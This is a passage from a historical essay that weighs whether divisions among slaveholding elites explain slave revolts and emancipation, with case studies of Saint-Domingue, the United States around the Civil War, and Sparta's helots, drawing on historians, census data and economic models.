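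Dubois puts more weight on organization. The conspirators linked plantations many miles apart and kept enough of their plan secret for more than a week. EHNE, which puts the masters' disunity first, also credits the skilled slaves who led the rising and who had learned about the whites' divisions by working close to whites. The two explanations support each other, because the rebels could have made little use of divisions they did not know about.

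Military experience also helped the insurgents. According to Gliech, about 88,000 Africans arrived in the last three years of the old regime, many from regions at war and some of them former soldiers. Dubois describes fighting methods familiar from the civil wars of the Kongo, in which small groups fired from cover, fell back and attacked again. Most insurgents began with farm tools, but by October 1791 many had muskets and swords and advanced in regular formations. In the earlier inequality, the share of the enslaved able to rise together was growing while the advantage of each armed free man was shrinking. More united masters would have faced the same men, but probably earlier, when they had learned less about fighting.

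Disunity among the free mattered most in prolonging the first campaign. It gave the insurgents more than a year without effective pursuit by a large force. By 1793 they could survive a serious offensive, and the foreign war gave them somewhere to go.

The war could also have saved slavery. Britain sent more than 20,000 soldiers in the 1790s, as Geggus records in *The British Army and the Slave Revolt*. They landed in September 1793 with planter support and upheld slavery in the districts they held. They left in 1798, beaten by disease and by an army under Toussaint Louverture. Louverture, a free black man, had joined the insurgents in November 1791, served Spain, and switched to the French Republic after the commissioners freed the slaves.

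### The expedition of 1802

The end of the colony's history is the hardest part to reconcile with the claim about cohesion. By 1801 Napoleon Bonaparte had silenced the factions in France and was making peace with Britain. He sent his brother-in-law, General Charles Leclerc, with about 20,000 soldiers, who landed in February 1802, and reinforcements at least doubled that number. Rival assemblies and commissioners no longer disputed the governor's orders. Leclerc had the backing of a single government that meant to restore its authority and, before long, slavery in the colonies.

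Leclerc succeeded at first, mainly because his opponents split. Toussaint's generals Henri Christophe and Jean-Jacques Dessalines submitted in the spring and took commands under the French. Toussaint agreed to terms in May, but Leclerc seized him in June and shipped him to France, where he died in prison.

Yellow fever killed French soldiers faster than ships could bring replacements, and Leclerc died of it in November 1802. News arrived that the French were restoring slavery in Guadeloupe. Cultivators who had refused to give up their guns were already in revolt, and in October Dessalines, Christophe and Alexandre Pétion, an officer of colour who had come out with the expedition, turned their troops against the French. When war with Britain resumed in May 1803, the Royal Navy blockaded the ports. The French surrendered that November, and on 1 January 1804 Dessalines proclaimed the independence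 of Haiti.

The October defections were a consequence of the attempt to re-enslave people who could fight back. Dessalines and Pétion both defected because they saw what French victory would mean for them and their troops. Someone defending the claim could still call this a split among the rulers, but that description does not fit Dessalines, a former slave whose soldiers were the people France wanted back in the fields. It is a little more plausible for Pétion, who was born free.

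A better defence is that slavery had broken down nine years earlier. Leclerc was invading a country whose people were free, armed and used to war, rather than holding down a subject majority. The claim is about how masters lose control, so a failed reconquest does not refute it. This defence also limits the claim. Cohesion may have been what the masters lacked in 1791, but by 1802 the French side was no longer short of it, and more would have made no difference.

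A comparison with Guadeloupe shows why the French failed to retake Saint-Domingue. In 1802 the same government sent a smaller army to Guadeloupe, which has the same climate, and by 1803, Dubois notes, most of the population there was back in slavery. The French were equally united in both places, but in Saint-Domingue they faced a much larger population with a far bigger and more experienced army, and they were still fighting it when the British returned.

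## The split between North and South in the United States

The claim about minority rule fits the United States badly, because enslaved people were a minority in all but two southern states. The 1860 census counted just under four million slaves, a little less than a third of the population of the slave states.

| Area | White | Enslaved | Free black | Enslaved share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina | 291,300 | 402,407 | 9,914 | 57% |
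| Mississippi | 353,899 | 436,631 | 773 | 55% |
| Louisiana | 357,456 | 331,726 | 18,647 | 47% |
| Virginia | 1,047,299 | 490,865 | 58,042 | 31% |
| The eleven Confederate states | 5,447,220 | 3,521,110 | 132,760 | 39% |
| Slave states that stayed in the Union, with Washington | 2,650,243 | 432,586 | 129,158 | 13% |
| All of these | 8,097,463 | 3,953,696 | 261,918 | 32% |

The case is still useful, partly because slaves outnumbered whites in some districts much as they did in the West Indies. The low country had nine slaves to each white, and the cotton counties along the Mississippi also had large slave majorities. In Issaquena County, one of these cotton counties, slaves made up about 92.5 per cent of the population, according to The Society Pages, which took the figure from a map of the period. Whites there would have had trouble keeping control alone. They relied on other counties and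 states, much as Plato's slave-owner relied on his city.

The ruling group also extended well beyond the South. Northerners had agreed in the Constitution to return runaways and help put down revolts, so they shared in holding the slaves down, though many of them never met a slave. Frederick Douglass, a leading abolitionist who had escaped from slavery, counted 350,000 slaveholders in a country of 26 million free white people in *The American Constitution and the Slave*, a speech he gave in Glasgow in March 1860. There were between six and seven free whites for every slave. Secession divided those whites within a year of the speech.

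### What the Union gave slaveholders

Article IV of the Constitution obliged the federal government to protect any state that asked for help against "domestic violence", and Congress could call out the militia to suppress insurrections. William Lloyd Garrison, the Boston editor who led the radical abolitionists, counted this federal protection among slavery's main supports. In *The American Union*, a manifesto on the Teaching American History website, he wrote that the constitutional bargain secured slavery against revolt by "the united physical force of the country".

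Slaveholders seldom needed federal forces. Nat Turner's followers killed at least 57 whites in Virginia in 1831. According to the historian Douglas Egerton in *Slave Resistance*, three companies of federal artillery and sailors from two warships arrived three days after the rising began, but local militiamen routed the rebels easily. In 1859 federal marines captured John Brown at Harpers Ferry, where militia had already trapped him.

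Even so, conspirators took the prospect of northern help for slaveholders seriously. Denmark Vesey, a free black man who planned a mass escape from Charleston in 1822, had read in the newspapers about Congress's dispute over admitting Missouri as a slave state. Egerton writes that Vesey hoped northern whites would be slow to come to the aid of southern whites. Egerton thinks slave plots in North America multiplied when whites were at odds, as in the election of 1800, when two parties threatened to take up arms and the blacksmith Gabriel planned to march on Richmond. Some of his other examples are wars against France and Spain, which are not splits among the rulers. None of these plots came close to ending slavery anywhere.

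The return of fugitives mattered more from day to day. The Constitution required it, and a 1793 law gave the work to both state and federal courts. By the 1840s many northern states had stopped cooperating. In 1842 the Supreme Court ruled that owners could seize runaways themselves but that the states did not have to help them (Hummel and Weingast 2006, *The Fugitive Slave Act of 1850*). Seven northern legislatures then forbade their officials to take part, or closed their jails to captured fugitives.

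The Fugitive Slave Act of 1850 made federal officers, rather than the states, responsible for returning people who had escaped slavery. To claim someone, an owner needed only an affidavit from his home state. The accused had no jury and could not testify. The commissioner who heard the case earned $10 for ruling that the accused was a slave and $5 for ruling otherwise. Officers could force bystanders to help, and anyone who obstructed the officers risked six months in prison, a $1,000 fine and another $1,000 in damages for each slave who escaped.

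The Fugitive Slave Act of 1850 was more effective than its reputation suggests. Hummel and Weingast cite a count of 332 cases over ten years in which almost nine in ten fugitives were returned to slavery. The historian R. J. M. Blackett's figures for the first fifteen months, reported in The New York Review of Books, are less favourable to the owners: 98 people were returned, 7 were freed, and 33 escaped or were rescued by crowds.

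Hummel and Weingast also see the Act as a test of loyalty. California was about to enter as a free state, which would end the South's equality in the Senate and thus its veto over national policy. Northern Democrats promised to accept a new slave state later, but no Congress can bind the next one, so southern members made them vote for something northern voters loathed. Northern Democrats backed the bill by 27 to 16, while 39 northern representatives and 15 senators stayed away from the vote. On this reading, the South was testing whether the national ruling group was cohesive enough, and in 1850 it just barely was.

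The Compromise of 1850 did not last the decade. In 1854 Congress let settlers in Kansas decide whether to allow slavery, and northern opponents formed the Republican Party to keep slavery out of the territories. Its candidate, Abraham Lincoln, won the presidency in November 1860 without a single southern electoral vote. South Carolina seceded in December, and ten more states had followed by June 1861. The split came well before slaveholders lost control of the plantations, though people who escaped slavery had helped to bring it about.

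### The argument for disunion

Some abolitionists had wanted the country to break up for thirty years. In *On the Constitution and the Union* (1832), Garrison asked Northerners whether they were not the "main pillars" of slavery's support. If the South dared to separate, he wrote, "the liberation of their slaves is certain". In another passage (quoted on Brewminate), he claimed that only northern force protected the South from "instant destruction", and that without it the scenes of Saint-Domingue would follow. A reader made the same case in a letter to Douglass (transcribed on FromThePage), arguing that the South was already doing everything it could to secure its slaves and that disunion would take away "the support of the United States bayonets".

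Garrison put "No Union with Slaveholders" on the masthead of his newspaper. According to the Massachusetts Historical Society's *No Union with Slaveholders*, the slogan also divided the abolitionists, and his opponents among them went into politics and organized the Liberty Party, then the Free Soil Party.

The argument is weak because, according to the census, whites outnumbered slaves by about three to two in the eleven states that seceded. The whites also had the guns, so they could do without northern troops, at least against their own slaves. A commentary in Milestone Documents' *Address to the Friends of Freedom and Emancipation in the United States* calls Garrison's prediction "logically dubious", but he did not really rest his case on it. In *On the Dissolution of the Union*, an 1855 speech available online from the Fair Use Repository, he told a critic that disunion "is not a question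 of consequences". He refused to swear an oath that pledged the army and navy to the masters, whatever came of refusing.

Douglass had once supported disunion, as Garrison did, but by 1860 he thought it cowardly. He compared it to leaving a pirate ship in the longboat, shouting "No union with pirates!", without returning the stolen goods. He argued that separation would give the North no new advantage over slavery. Slaveholders would like nothing better than to shut themselves away from Congress and northern opinion, and they dreaded an antislavery government, which voters were about to elect. As he predicted, slaveholders chose separation when that government was elected. They had the most to lose, yet they voluntarily gave up northern military protection and the fugitive slave law, so they can't have thought slavery would fall without that help.

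### Hummel and the price of a runaway

Jeffrey Rogers Hummel, an economist and historian, offers a version of the disunion argument in which Northern soldiers matter little and the main issue is who bears the burden of enforcing slavery. His dissertation, *Deadweight Loss and the American Civil War*, holds that slavery made money for slaveholders but cost the southern economy more than they gained, and that it survived on subsidies from every level of government. In the South, compulsory patrols put part of the burden on men who owned no slaves. According to a sympathetic review by the Future of Freedom Foundation, a libertarian group, Hummel argues that the fugitive slave clause also put part of it on Northerners.

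The patrols alone aren't enough to support this argument. Hummel estimated from the fines for missing patrol that the duty cost $4.5 million a year, according to Slavery Remembrance Day (2025), a blog. He meant this as a lower bound, but it comes to little more than a dollar a year for each slave, which planters could have paid themselves at a time when a healthy young man sold for about $1,200.

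Runaways are the stronger part. The census recorded only 1,011 permanent escapes in 1850 and 803 in 1860, or two or three for every 10,000 slaves. But Hummel and Weingast point out that most runaways were men in their prime, the most expensive slaves, and that more than half came from five states along or near the northern border. They estimate the effect on prices. A buyer pays today for years of future work, and if there is a chance p each year that the man escapes for good, the expected value of that work falls. With interest at 10 per cent, the price becomes

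PVₚ = (1 − p) · PV₀ · 0.10 / (0.10 + p)

PV₀ is the price the man would sell for if he could never escape. If that price is $1,200, a yearly risk of escape of one in a thousand lowers it by only $13. A risk of one in a hundred lowers it to $1,080, one in twenty to $760, and one in ten to $540.

For prime-age men in Delaware, the risk of escape was 5.68 per cent in 1850 and 3.34 per cent in 1860. Delaware had fewer than 1,800 slaves of all ages in 1860, so a few escapes made a large difference to the rate. Missouri is a better guide. The risk there was about 0.4 per cent, which by the same formula lowers the price by 4 or 5 per cent. Slavery was still retreating along the border. Between 1830 and 1860, the enslaved share of the population fell from 23 to 13 per cent in Maryland and from 17.5 to under 10 per cent in Missouri. Hummel and Weingast accept that the rich cotton land of the Southwest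 also drew slaves away, and do not try to separate the two causes.

Hummel therefore predicts that if the North had let the South go and stopped returning fugitives, the border states would have lost their slaves first. Free soil would then have extended farther south, and the next tier of states would have faced the same losses. In a passage that the Future of Freedom Foundation quotes, he says slavery in the new southern country would have been gone by 1900 at the latest, and perhaps within four years. His model is Brazil, where slavery collapsed nationally four years after one region became free.

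Stanley Engerman, an economic historian who reviewed the first edition of Hummel's book for the Independent Institute, complained that it gave no time span for slavery's end. He noted that slavery in Brazil and Cuba was also dying politically, yet lasted into the 1880s. American slave prices were high and rising, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that slavery was about to collapse.

Hummel and Weingast's own formula presents a further difficulty. It implies that even if one man in ten escaped every year, the others would still sell for $540 each. Their owners could keep working them or sell them, and would have no reason to free them. A Confederacy at peace could also have stationed its army on the border. Hummel may be right that disunion would have ended slavery sooner, but this was never tested because the North fought to keep the South in the Union.

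### From secession to emancipation

Secession began to undo the legal protection for slaveholders almost at once. On 23 May 1861, the day Virginia's voters ratified secession, three enslaved men, Frank Baker, Shepard Mallory and James Townsend, fled by boat to Fort Monroe, a Union post on the Virginia coast. Their owner, a Confederate colonel, had set them to work on a gun battery. A Confederate officer came to reclaim them under the Fugitive Slave Act of 1850. General Benjamin Butler, a lawyer in civilian life, answered that the Act did not apply to a foreign country, which Virginia now claimed to be. He kept the men as "contraband of war", the term for enemy property with a military use. By the end of July, some 900 people had come to the fort.

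Congress and the president then opened the way to freedom for more slaves in stages. The First Confiscation Act, of August 1861, ended owners' claims to slaves they had let Confederate forces use. In March 1862 Congress forbade Union officers to return any fugitives. The Second Confiscation Act, that July, freed slaves who reached Union lines if their owners were rebels. Lincoln's Emancipation Proclamation of 1 January 1863 declared all slaves in areas still in rebellion free, whoever owned them, and opened the army to black men. It left out Tennessee, parts of Louisiana and Virginia, and the four slave states that had stayed in the Union.

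About 180,000 black men served in the Union army, most of them from slave states, and nearly 20,000 more served in the navy. The Union was bidding for the help of the enslaved, as the commissioners in Saint-Domingue had done, but on a much larger scale. Even in Kentucky, which had never seceded and where the Proclamation did not apply, nearly 24,000 black men enlisted and became free by doing so. The Confederacy made its own bid in March 1865, when its Congress voted to enlist slaves, but the war ended within weeks.

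The effect of the split is plainest in the Thirteenth Amendment, which abolished slavery throughout the country. The House of Representatives passed it in January 1865, and the states completed ratification in December. An amendment needs three-quarters of the states, so the fifteen slave states, voting together, could have blocked this one until the country had sixty states. Engerman notes that in the 1850s Lincoln himself thought slavery might take about a hundred years to end. By seceding, eleven of the fifteen gave up their veto and turned the federal army against them.

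That last point makes the case hard to classify. The North's withdrawal of help opened a legal gap at Fort Monroe, but only because a Union garrison was there to receive the fugitives, and most of what followed depended on invasion. The Union army can be described as an outside power, as Confederates saw it, or, if the North is counted among the rulers, as one part of the ruling group fighting another.

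### The general strike

W. E. B. Du Bois argued in *Black Reconstruction in America* (1935) that the enslaved conducted a general strike. In his account, they watched to see where their interest lay, and once the Union army looked likely to free them, they moved their labour from the planters who fed the Confederacy to the invading army. He thought that perhaps half a million people took part directly, and that the Confederacy could not survive losing first these workers and then the soldiers whom the Union recruited from among them.

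Other historians reply that emancipation depended first on the army. James McPherson argues in the essay *Who Freed the Slaves?* that there would have been no emancipation without the war and Lincoln's determination to win it. Most slaves stayed where they were until federal troops came close, and those who gained freedom could lose it when the troops left. Confederate soldiers who invaded Pennsylvania in 1863 seized black people there and sent them south.

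Patrick Rael, whose *Eighty-Eight Years* compares the end of slavery in the United States with its end elsewhere, has objected to how people frame this dispute. He wrote in the Claremont Review of Books that to say the enslaved played a role in their liberation "is hardly to assert that they ...".

McPherson's account fits the pattern of escapes better, since only about half a million people fled, roughly one slave in eight, and mainly where the army was within reach. But Du Bois better explains why the army came to free slaves. Congress had no plan for fugitives in May 1861, when three men reached Fort Monroe. They and the thousands who followed forced commanders to decide whether to feed them, use them or hand them back to the enemy. Du Bois's term "strike" suggests more coordination than the evidence shows, but the enslaved chose to flee at great risk, and each escape moved a worker from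 the Confederate side to the Union side.

### Rich and poor in the Confederacy

The Confederacy also depended on cohesion among whites, because most of its white families owned no slaves. *Selected Statistics on Slavery in the United States* gives the share of free families with slaves in 1860 as 49 per cent in Mississippi, 37 per cent in Georgia and 26 per cent in Virginia. Soldiers complained of "a rich man's war, but a poor man's fight". If slaveholders had really stayed at home while others died for their property, the ruling group would have been seriously divided.

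Hall, Huff and Kuriwaki (2019), in *Wealth, Slaveownership, and Fighting for the Confederacy*, tested the complaint using data on about 3.9 million free people. They combined the 1850 census of the eleven future Confederate states with the government's lists of slaveholders, then searched the rosters of Confederate soldiers for names that sounded the same. Households with slaves sent more men than households without. Becoming a slaveholder was associated with 0.12 more soldiers per household, and each additional slave with only 0.017 more.

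Families with slaves might have differed from others in other ways, so the three researchers studied an 1832 lottery in which Georgia gave away land it had taken from the Cherokee. Officials drew names from one drum and plots from another, so luck alone decided who won. The researchers identified 13,414 household heads who were almost certainly eligible for two draws and compared the winners with the rest. By 1850 the winners' households owned 0.94 more slaves on average. In the war they supplied an average of 0.3 more soldiers, and they were about four percentage points more likely to supply any. Winners also had more sons, but the share of men in their families who fought was higher too, by about six percentage points. The difference already existed in 1861, before conscription.

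Matching people by name produces errors, and no list of the losers survives. Even so, a random windfall provides about the best evidence on motives available for the 1860s. The people with the most at stake fought in the war themselves, as elite cohesion requires.

The same data show how much the Confederacy depended on households without slaves. More than 410,000 of them supplied soldiers, over twice the total number of slaveholding households. They were less willing to serve than slaveholders, though, and their willingness varied by place. Across 692 counties, the two groups' rates of service had a correlation of 0.82, so local pressure probably affected both. But in Virginia, North Carolina and Arkansas, men without slaves were less likely to serve where slaveholders were more common.

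Some white Southerners refused to support the Confederacy. Hall and colleagues quote a former Confederate officer who came home to Fannin County, in the Georgia mountains, and judged perhaps two-thirds of the people disloyal. Georgia's governor, Joseph Brown, obstructed the draft. Virginia's western counties broke away and became a separate state in 1863. The historian Richard Current estimated that around 100,000 white men from the Confederate states served in the Union army, many of them from the mountains of Tennessee. Official returns show roughly as many desertions from the Confederate army, and the true number was probably higher. In September 1864 Jefferson Davis, the Confederate president, told a crowd in Macon that two-thirds of the soldiers were absent, most of them without leave.

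Historians who blame the Confederacy's defeat on a loss of morale usually attribute that loss to class divisions of this kind, according to Engerman's review for the Independent Institute. Hummel instead attributes it to Davis's centralized government. Military defeats caused much of the disunity, though disunity may then have hastened the Confederacy's final defeat. Much of the desertion came after years of casualties and lost battles, and Davis was speaking three weeks after the fall of Atlanta.

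These quarrels also had little direct effect on the plantations. Opposition was strongest in the hills, where there were few slaves to guard. The planters' main difficulty was that the same white men could not both fight the Union and watch the slaves. In October 1862 the Confederate Congress excused one white man from the draft on each plantation with twenty or more slaves, saying this was needed to police the country. Poorer whites hated the exemption. It kept guards on the plantations but angered the men at the front, which somewhat weakened the rulers' unity.

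### Why there was no large rising

No slave revolt on the scale of Saint-Domingue occurred in the United States in 1861 or later, although one would be expected in 1861 if division among the rulers is what lets the enslaved rise. Some slaves did make plans. Near Natchez, Mississippi, slaves discussed a revolt soon after the war began, and planters hanged the suspects. Egerton adds that seven slaves were hanged in Charleston in April 1861.

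One reason is that the division ran between regions. In Saint-Domingue the factions shared towns and parishes, and each could arm slaves against its neighbours. In the cotton and rice districts the planters were on one side, and The New York Review of Books notes that their sense of common interest had grown stronger under abolitionist attack. The enemy faction was hundreds of miles away behind an army. Mobilization had also armed more white men than ever before, and a rising would have had to face the many who were in camps.

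The enslaved also had a better option than revolt, which was to join the northern army. Older people with long memories advised the young to wait for it, Egerton writes, and Du Bois saw no sense in revolting against armed masters who seemed to be winning. A man who reached Union lines could get a rifle, officers and a supply train. The boldest, who might otherwise have led a revolt, were the most likely to go, as they had been in the American Revolution. Northern politicians also preferred enlistment to revolt. In the Emancipation Proclamation, Lincoln asked the people it freed to abstain from violence except in self-defence. Egerton describes the black regiments as part of the largest slave rebellion in the country's history. If he is right, the enslaved did revolt, but under federal command and mostly outside the territory that the masters still controlled.

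The planters on the Sea Islands of South Carolina lost their claim on the Union's protection when their state seceded on 20 December 1860. Though heavily outnumbered, they kept control for more than ten months, until a Union fleet captured Port Royal Sound on 7 November 1861. The planters fled almost at once, and some 10,000 slaves stayed behind, many ignoring orders to leave with their masters. Ten months is too short to test Hummel's slow drain of runaways, but the planters' continued control during that time counts against Garrison's expectation that slavery would collapse as soon as the North stopped protecting it.

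## The shrinking citizen body of Sparta

Sparta lost most of its helots in the winter of 370/369 BC. It had far fewer citizens by then than a century earlier, but they were not at war with one another, and no region had broken away. Whether the fall in citizen numbers supports the claim about cohesion depends on why men dropped out of the citizen body and what they did afterwards.

### Citizens, perioikoi and helots

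The Spartiates lived in Sparta itself and held all the political power. The *perioikoi*, or "dwellers-around", were free people in some two dozen dependent towns. They ran their own local affairs and fought in Sparta's army, but had no vote in its assembly. The helots farmed the Spartiates' land. *The Sparta Game* (Ober and Weingast 2016) puts the whole population at its height at about 250,000, with 35,000 in Spartiate families, 55,000 perioikoi and 160,000 helots. On these very rough figures, helots outnumbered citizens by between four and five to one but all free people by less than two to one, so the Spartiates depended heavily on the perioikoi.

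Sparta made the Messenians into helots by conquest, probably in the early seventh century, as van Wees argues in *Conquerors and Serfs*. The Spartan poet Tyrtaeus, writing about two generations later, compared the Messenians to donkeys carrying half of each harvest to their masters. A master could not free helots or sell them abroad, and they usually kept their families and probably their villages. Hodkinson points out in *Spartiates, helots and the direction of the agrarian economy* that the masters lived in Sparta, not on their estates, and took a share of the crop instead of labour. This suggests that many helots, at least those far from the city, farmed with little supervision.

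The Spartans relied partly on terror to control the helots, where other slaveholders used overseers. Every year the Spartan state declared war on the helots, and young Spartiates in a body called the *krypteia* killed any who stood out. Thucydides, in *History of the Peloponnesian War*, writes that the Spartans once invited the helots to name those among them who had fought best, and promised these men freedom. About 2,000 came forward and celebrated at the temples. The Spartans then secretly killed them, reasoning that the first to claim freedom would be the most likely to rebel.

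Each citizen belonged to a common mess, where rich and poor soldiers ate together. Every month he had to bring it barley flour, wine, cheese and figs from his own land. According to Aristotle's account, reprinted in Ancient History Sourcebook's *On the Lacedaemonian Constitution*, a man who could not provide his share lost his citizenship, whereas in Crete public stocks supplied the meals. Those who lost their rights were probably the *hypomeiones*, or "inferiors".

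Aristotle thought the ephorate, a board of five magistrates who supervised even the kings, did more to hold the citizens together. Any citizen, however poor, could become an ephor, so ordinary citizens wanted the constitution to last. Sparta also had two kings, and Aristotle reports a belief that their quarrels helped to preserve the state. Rivalry among leaders was normal in Sparta and did not by itself endanger control of the helots.

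### How many citizens there were

The main figures come from Herodotus, from Xenophon, in *Hellenica*, from Aristotle, and from Plutarch, in *Life of Agis*.

| Date | Full citizens | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 480 BC | About 8,000 men | Herodotus |
| 371 BC | About 700 men at the battle of Leuctra | Xenophon |
| Later fourth century | Fewer than 1,000 men | Aristotle |
| About 244 BC | At most 700 families, perhaps 100 of them with land | Plutarch |

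Each figure has problems. Herodotus's is suspiciously round and comes from a speech by an exiled Spartan king to the king of Persia, though it fits his report of 5,000 Spartiates at the battle of Plataea a year later. Plutarch probably relied on the historian Phylarchus, who had reason to exaggerate the decline because he admired the kings who tried to reverse it.

Xenophon's figure for Leuctra covers only part of the citizen body. Sparta sent four of its six army divisions, some 2,500 men, according to Hawkins (2011) in *Spartans and Perioikoi*. If the other two divisions had the same proportion of citizens, there were about 1,050 citizens in the age groups called up. Adding older men brings the total close to the 1,300 that Ober and Weingast give, but they put all 1,300 in the battle line, nearly twice Xenophon's number. About 400 citizens died in the battle, which would take the total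 below 1,000, as Aristotle says.

Even allowing generously for error, the number of citizens fell by about five-sixths between 480 and 371. The decline averaged less than 2 per cent a year, slow enough for each generation to get used to it.

### Why the citizens disappeared

Aristotle blamed the decline in citizen numbers on the distribution of land. He wrote that Sparta's territory could have supported 30,000 infantry and 1,500 cavalry, but a few people had come to own most of it. Women held nearly two-fifths of the land, because there were many heiresses and dowries were large.

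Hodkinson's *Property and Wealth in Classical Sparta* (2000), according to a review in Bryn Mawr Classical Review, explains how the citizen body could shrink without any change in the law. Spartan land was private and unequally divided from early on. Parents left it to all their children, daughters included, and rich families married one another. An ordinary holding of about 18 hectares, worked on average by five helot families, could normally feed a citizen's household and cover his mess dues. But two sons who split it would have had only nine hectares each unless they married women with land, and rich men were competing for those women.

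The great earthquake of about 464 BC killed many citizens, and so did the wars of the fifth century. These deaths alone do not explain a lasting decline in citizen numbers, because they left more land for each survivor, which should have made the mess dues easier to pay. Hodkinson argues that the deaths sped up the concentration of land, because much of the inherited land went to families that were already rich. The deaths also produced more heiresses, whom rich men married.

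There is less evidence on births. Sparta excused a father of three sons from military service and a father of four from all public burdens, which suggests the authorities were worried about the birth rate. Aristotle thought the policy self-defeating, since more sons meant more poor men. A family that wanted its heirs to remain citizens had good reason to have few of them. Ober and Weingast note that the population of the Greek world was growing in the fourth century, so any shortage of births was probably peculiar to Sparta and may have resulted from its land system.

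Plutarch's simpler explanation is that an ephor named Epitadeus, after quarrelling with his son, carried a law that let a man give or leave his land to anyone, and the powerful then bought up all the land. Schütrumpf (1987), in *The Rhetra of Epitadeus*, calls the law a Platonist's fiction, and Hodkinson also rejects it. Plutarch also places the law after Sparta's victory over Athens in 404, too late to explain a shortage of citizens that was already clear in the last quarter of the fifth century.

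### Ober and Weingast's model

Josiah Ober and Barry Weingast treat Sparta as a game, a situation where each person's best choice depends on what the others do. They argue in words, without assigning payoffs. The players are the Spartiates, rich and poor. Helots and foreign enemies matter mainly as a constant danger.

Under the model's proportionality principle, a ruling elite is stable only if each member's share of the *rents*, here the income from helot labour, matches the damage he could do by turning against the regime. No member then has both a reason to overturn the arrangement and the strength to do it.

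In Sparta the principle required equal shares. Citizens fought as heavy infantry in close formation, with the same training and equipment, so each was about as dangerous as the next. But the old families held large estates in Laconia and did not want to give them up. On this account, the Spartans solved the problem by leaving wealth unequal and making public consumption equal. Everyone brought the same food to the mess, in an amount the poorest member could supply, and ate the same meal. This also gave the rich a reason to accept a fairly even division of Messenia, because the smallest holding determined how well they ate.

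Each Spartiate gained by keeping to the arrangement as long as the others did. Poor citizens got land, helots, honour and freedom from work, while rich ones kept their estates but had to put up with plain food in public. Both faced disaster if the citizens failed to unite against a revolt. Each citizen was tempted to let others do the fighting, the training and the terrorising of helots, so the citizens watched one another, and anyone who fell short of his duties risked losing his rank.

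The same rule caused the collapse. When a man could not pay his dues, his messmates had three reasons to expel him: the law required it, somebody would get his land, and the average contribution would rise once the poorest member had gone. Expelling him also meant one fewer soldier, but the whole city shared that loss.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that Sparta has 3,000 citizens and that losing one reduces the citizens' security by 30 units in total, or 0.01 each. If a mess expels a man, the fifteen who remain gain 1 unit between them from his land and the better food, and lose only 0.15 units of security. They therefore expel him, although the city loses thirty times what they gain.

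The Spartiates reduced their own numbers by collectively enforcing their common rules. The process that weakened them looks more like discipline than division, and it could have happened without anyone being malicious or disloyal.

The Spartans had escaped an earlier crisis by admitting more men to citizenship. Ober and Weingast suppose that in the seventh or early sixth century the old elite recruited thousands of new citizens with land taken from the Messenians. By the fourth century there was no new land to hand out, so new citizens would have needed land from the rich. Ober and Weingast's model implies that the rich would refuse to give it up until it was too late.

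### Where the model fits badly

The account of how the system began is largely conjecture. No ancient source describes the bargain, and Ober and Weingast admit that they do not know why the Spartans chose this solution over others. They also put the number of men who received land in Messenia at about 9,000. Hodkinson argues that the tradition of equal land lots was invented later, but the model could still hold if he is right, since it requires only that the smallest holding be large enough to cover the dues.

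A more serious weakness is Ober and Weingast's claim that men who lost their citizenship no longer had an incentive to help hold the helots down. Nearly three-quarters of the men in Sparta's divisions at Leuctra were not full citizens. Most historians think they were perioikoi. Hawkins thinks most of them were inferiors, who had received Spartan training and could be drilled alongside citizens, though he acknowledges that the direct evidence is slight. If he is right, men expelled from their messes often lost their citizenship but continued to serve as soldiers.

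Rich Spartiates did not always gain by expelling the poor. Hodkinson shows that they sponsored the sons of poorer families through the public upbringing and gave extra food to their messes, gaining followers in return. They therefore had some reason to keep those followers in the citizen body. The model needs to explain why this patronage saved so few poor Spartiates from losing their citizenship.

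### The revolt of the 460s

The largest helot revolt on record began with the earthquake. Thucydides says that the helots, most of them descendants of the conquered Messenians, withdrew to Mount Ithome in Messenia, and that two towns of perioikoi joined them. The Spartans could not take the stronghold and called in their allies, including the Athenians, who had a reputation for siege warfare. The Spartans soon sent the Athenians home, fearing that they might side with the rebels, but kept their other allies. In the tenth year the rebels surrendered on condition that they could leave the Peloponnese safely.

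*Cimon's Dismissal, Ephialtes' Revolution*, an article on the Athenian expedition, calls for a reappraisal of how serious the earthquake and the revolt were, but the order of events is clearer than their scale. The earthquake came first. It killed citizens and threw the survivors into disorder, and the helots seized the opportunity. Thucydides mentions no quarrel among the citizens beforehand, and the two towns that changed sides did so as part of the revolt.

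The episode shows that a revolt can happen without a split among the citizens. It fits the narrower claim about breakdown fairly well, because the citizens stayed united and kept Messenia for another ninety years. But they did so with the help of allied troops and by letting the rebels go. They also sent the Athenians away, which suggests that they would rather do without good soldiers than depend on men they did not trust.

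### Cinadon's conspiracy

About 399 BC an informer told the ephors of a plot led by Cinadon, a strong and brave young man who was not a full citizen. According to Xenophon, Cinadon had taken the informer to the edge of the market-place and asked him to count the Spartiates. The informer counted a king, the ephors, the elders and about forty others. Cinadon said these men were the enemy and the other four thousand people there were allies. He added that on each country estate the master was one enemy among many friends. He also claimed that whenever anyone mentioned the Spartiates to helots, freed helots, inferiors or perioikoi, none of these people could hide that they would gladly eat the Spartiates raw.

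The plotters who served in the army already had weapons. Everyone else could use the axes, sickles and spits on sale in the iron market.

The ephors consulted a few elders without even calling the council known as the Little Assembly. They sent Cinadon to Aulon, supposedly to arrest some people there, with an escort that had orders to arrest him. He suspected nothing, because he had done such jobs for them before. Under questioning he named his accomplices. When asked why he had plotted, he said that he wished to be inferior to no one in Lacedaemon, the Spartan state.

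This plot is the best evidence that the shrinking of the citizen body could lead to a split. A man whom Sparta had trained and trusted but kept out of the citizen body planned to bring in the helots against those who had excluded him. He would have been seeking helot support much as the free factions in Saint-Domingue later sought the support of enslaved people.

But Cinadon told the informer that very few people knew of the plot. He expected the four thousand to join, but Xenophon does not say that anyone had asked them. Cinadon gave his own rank as his motive, and nothing suggests that he meant to free the helots. The remaining citizens were few, but their leaders acted quickly and quietly, and no rising followed.

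### Leuctra and the loss of Messenia

In 371 BC an army led by Thebes defeated the Spartans at Leuctra, in central Greece. The next year the Arcadians, Sparta's neighbours to the north, urged the Thebans to invade Laconia and told them how short of men it was. The Thebans hesitated because the country was hard to enter, but they invaded after some perioikoi promised to revolt as soon as the army appeared.

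Sparta had no walls, so its few citizens stood guard at intervals, and the authorities promised freedom to any helot who would fight. More than 6,000 enrolled, so many that the Spartans feared them until mercenaries and allied troops proved loyal. Other helots went over to the Thebans. Kennell, in *Agreste genus*, thinks that most of these came from Laconia, which had not been conquered in the Messenian wars and had less of a history of revolt.

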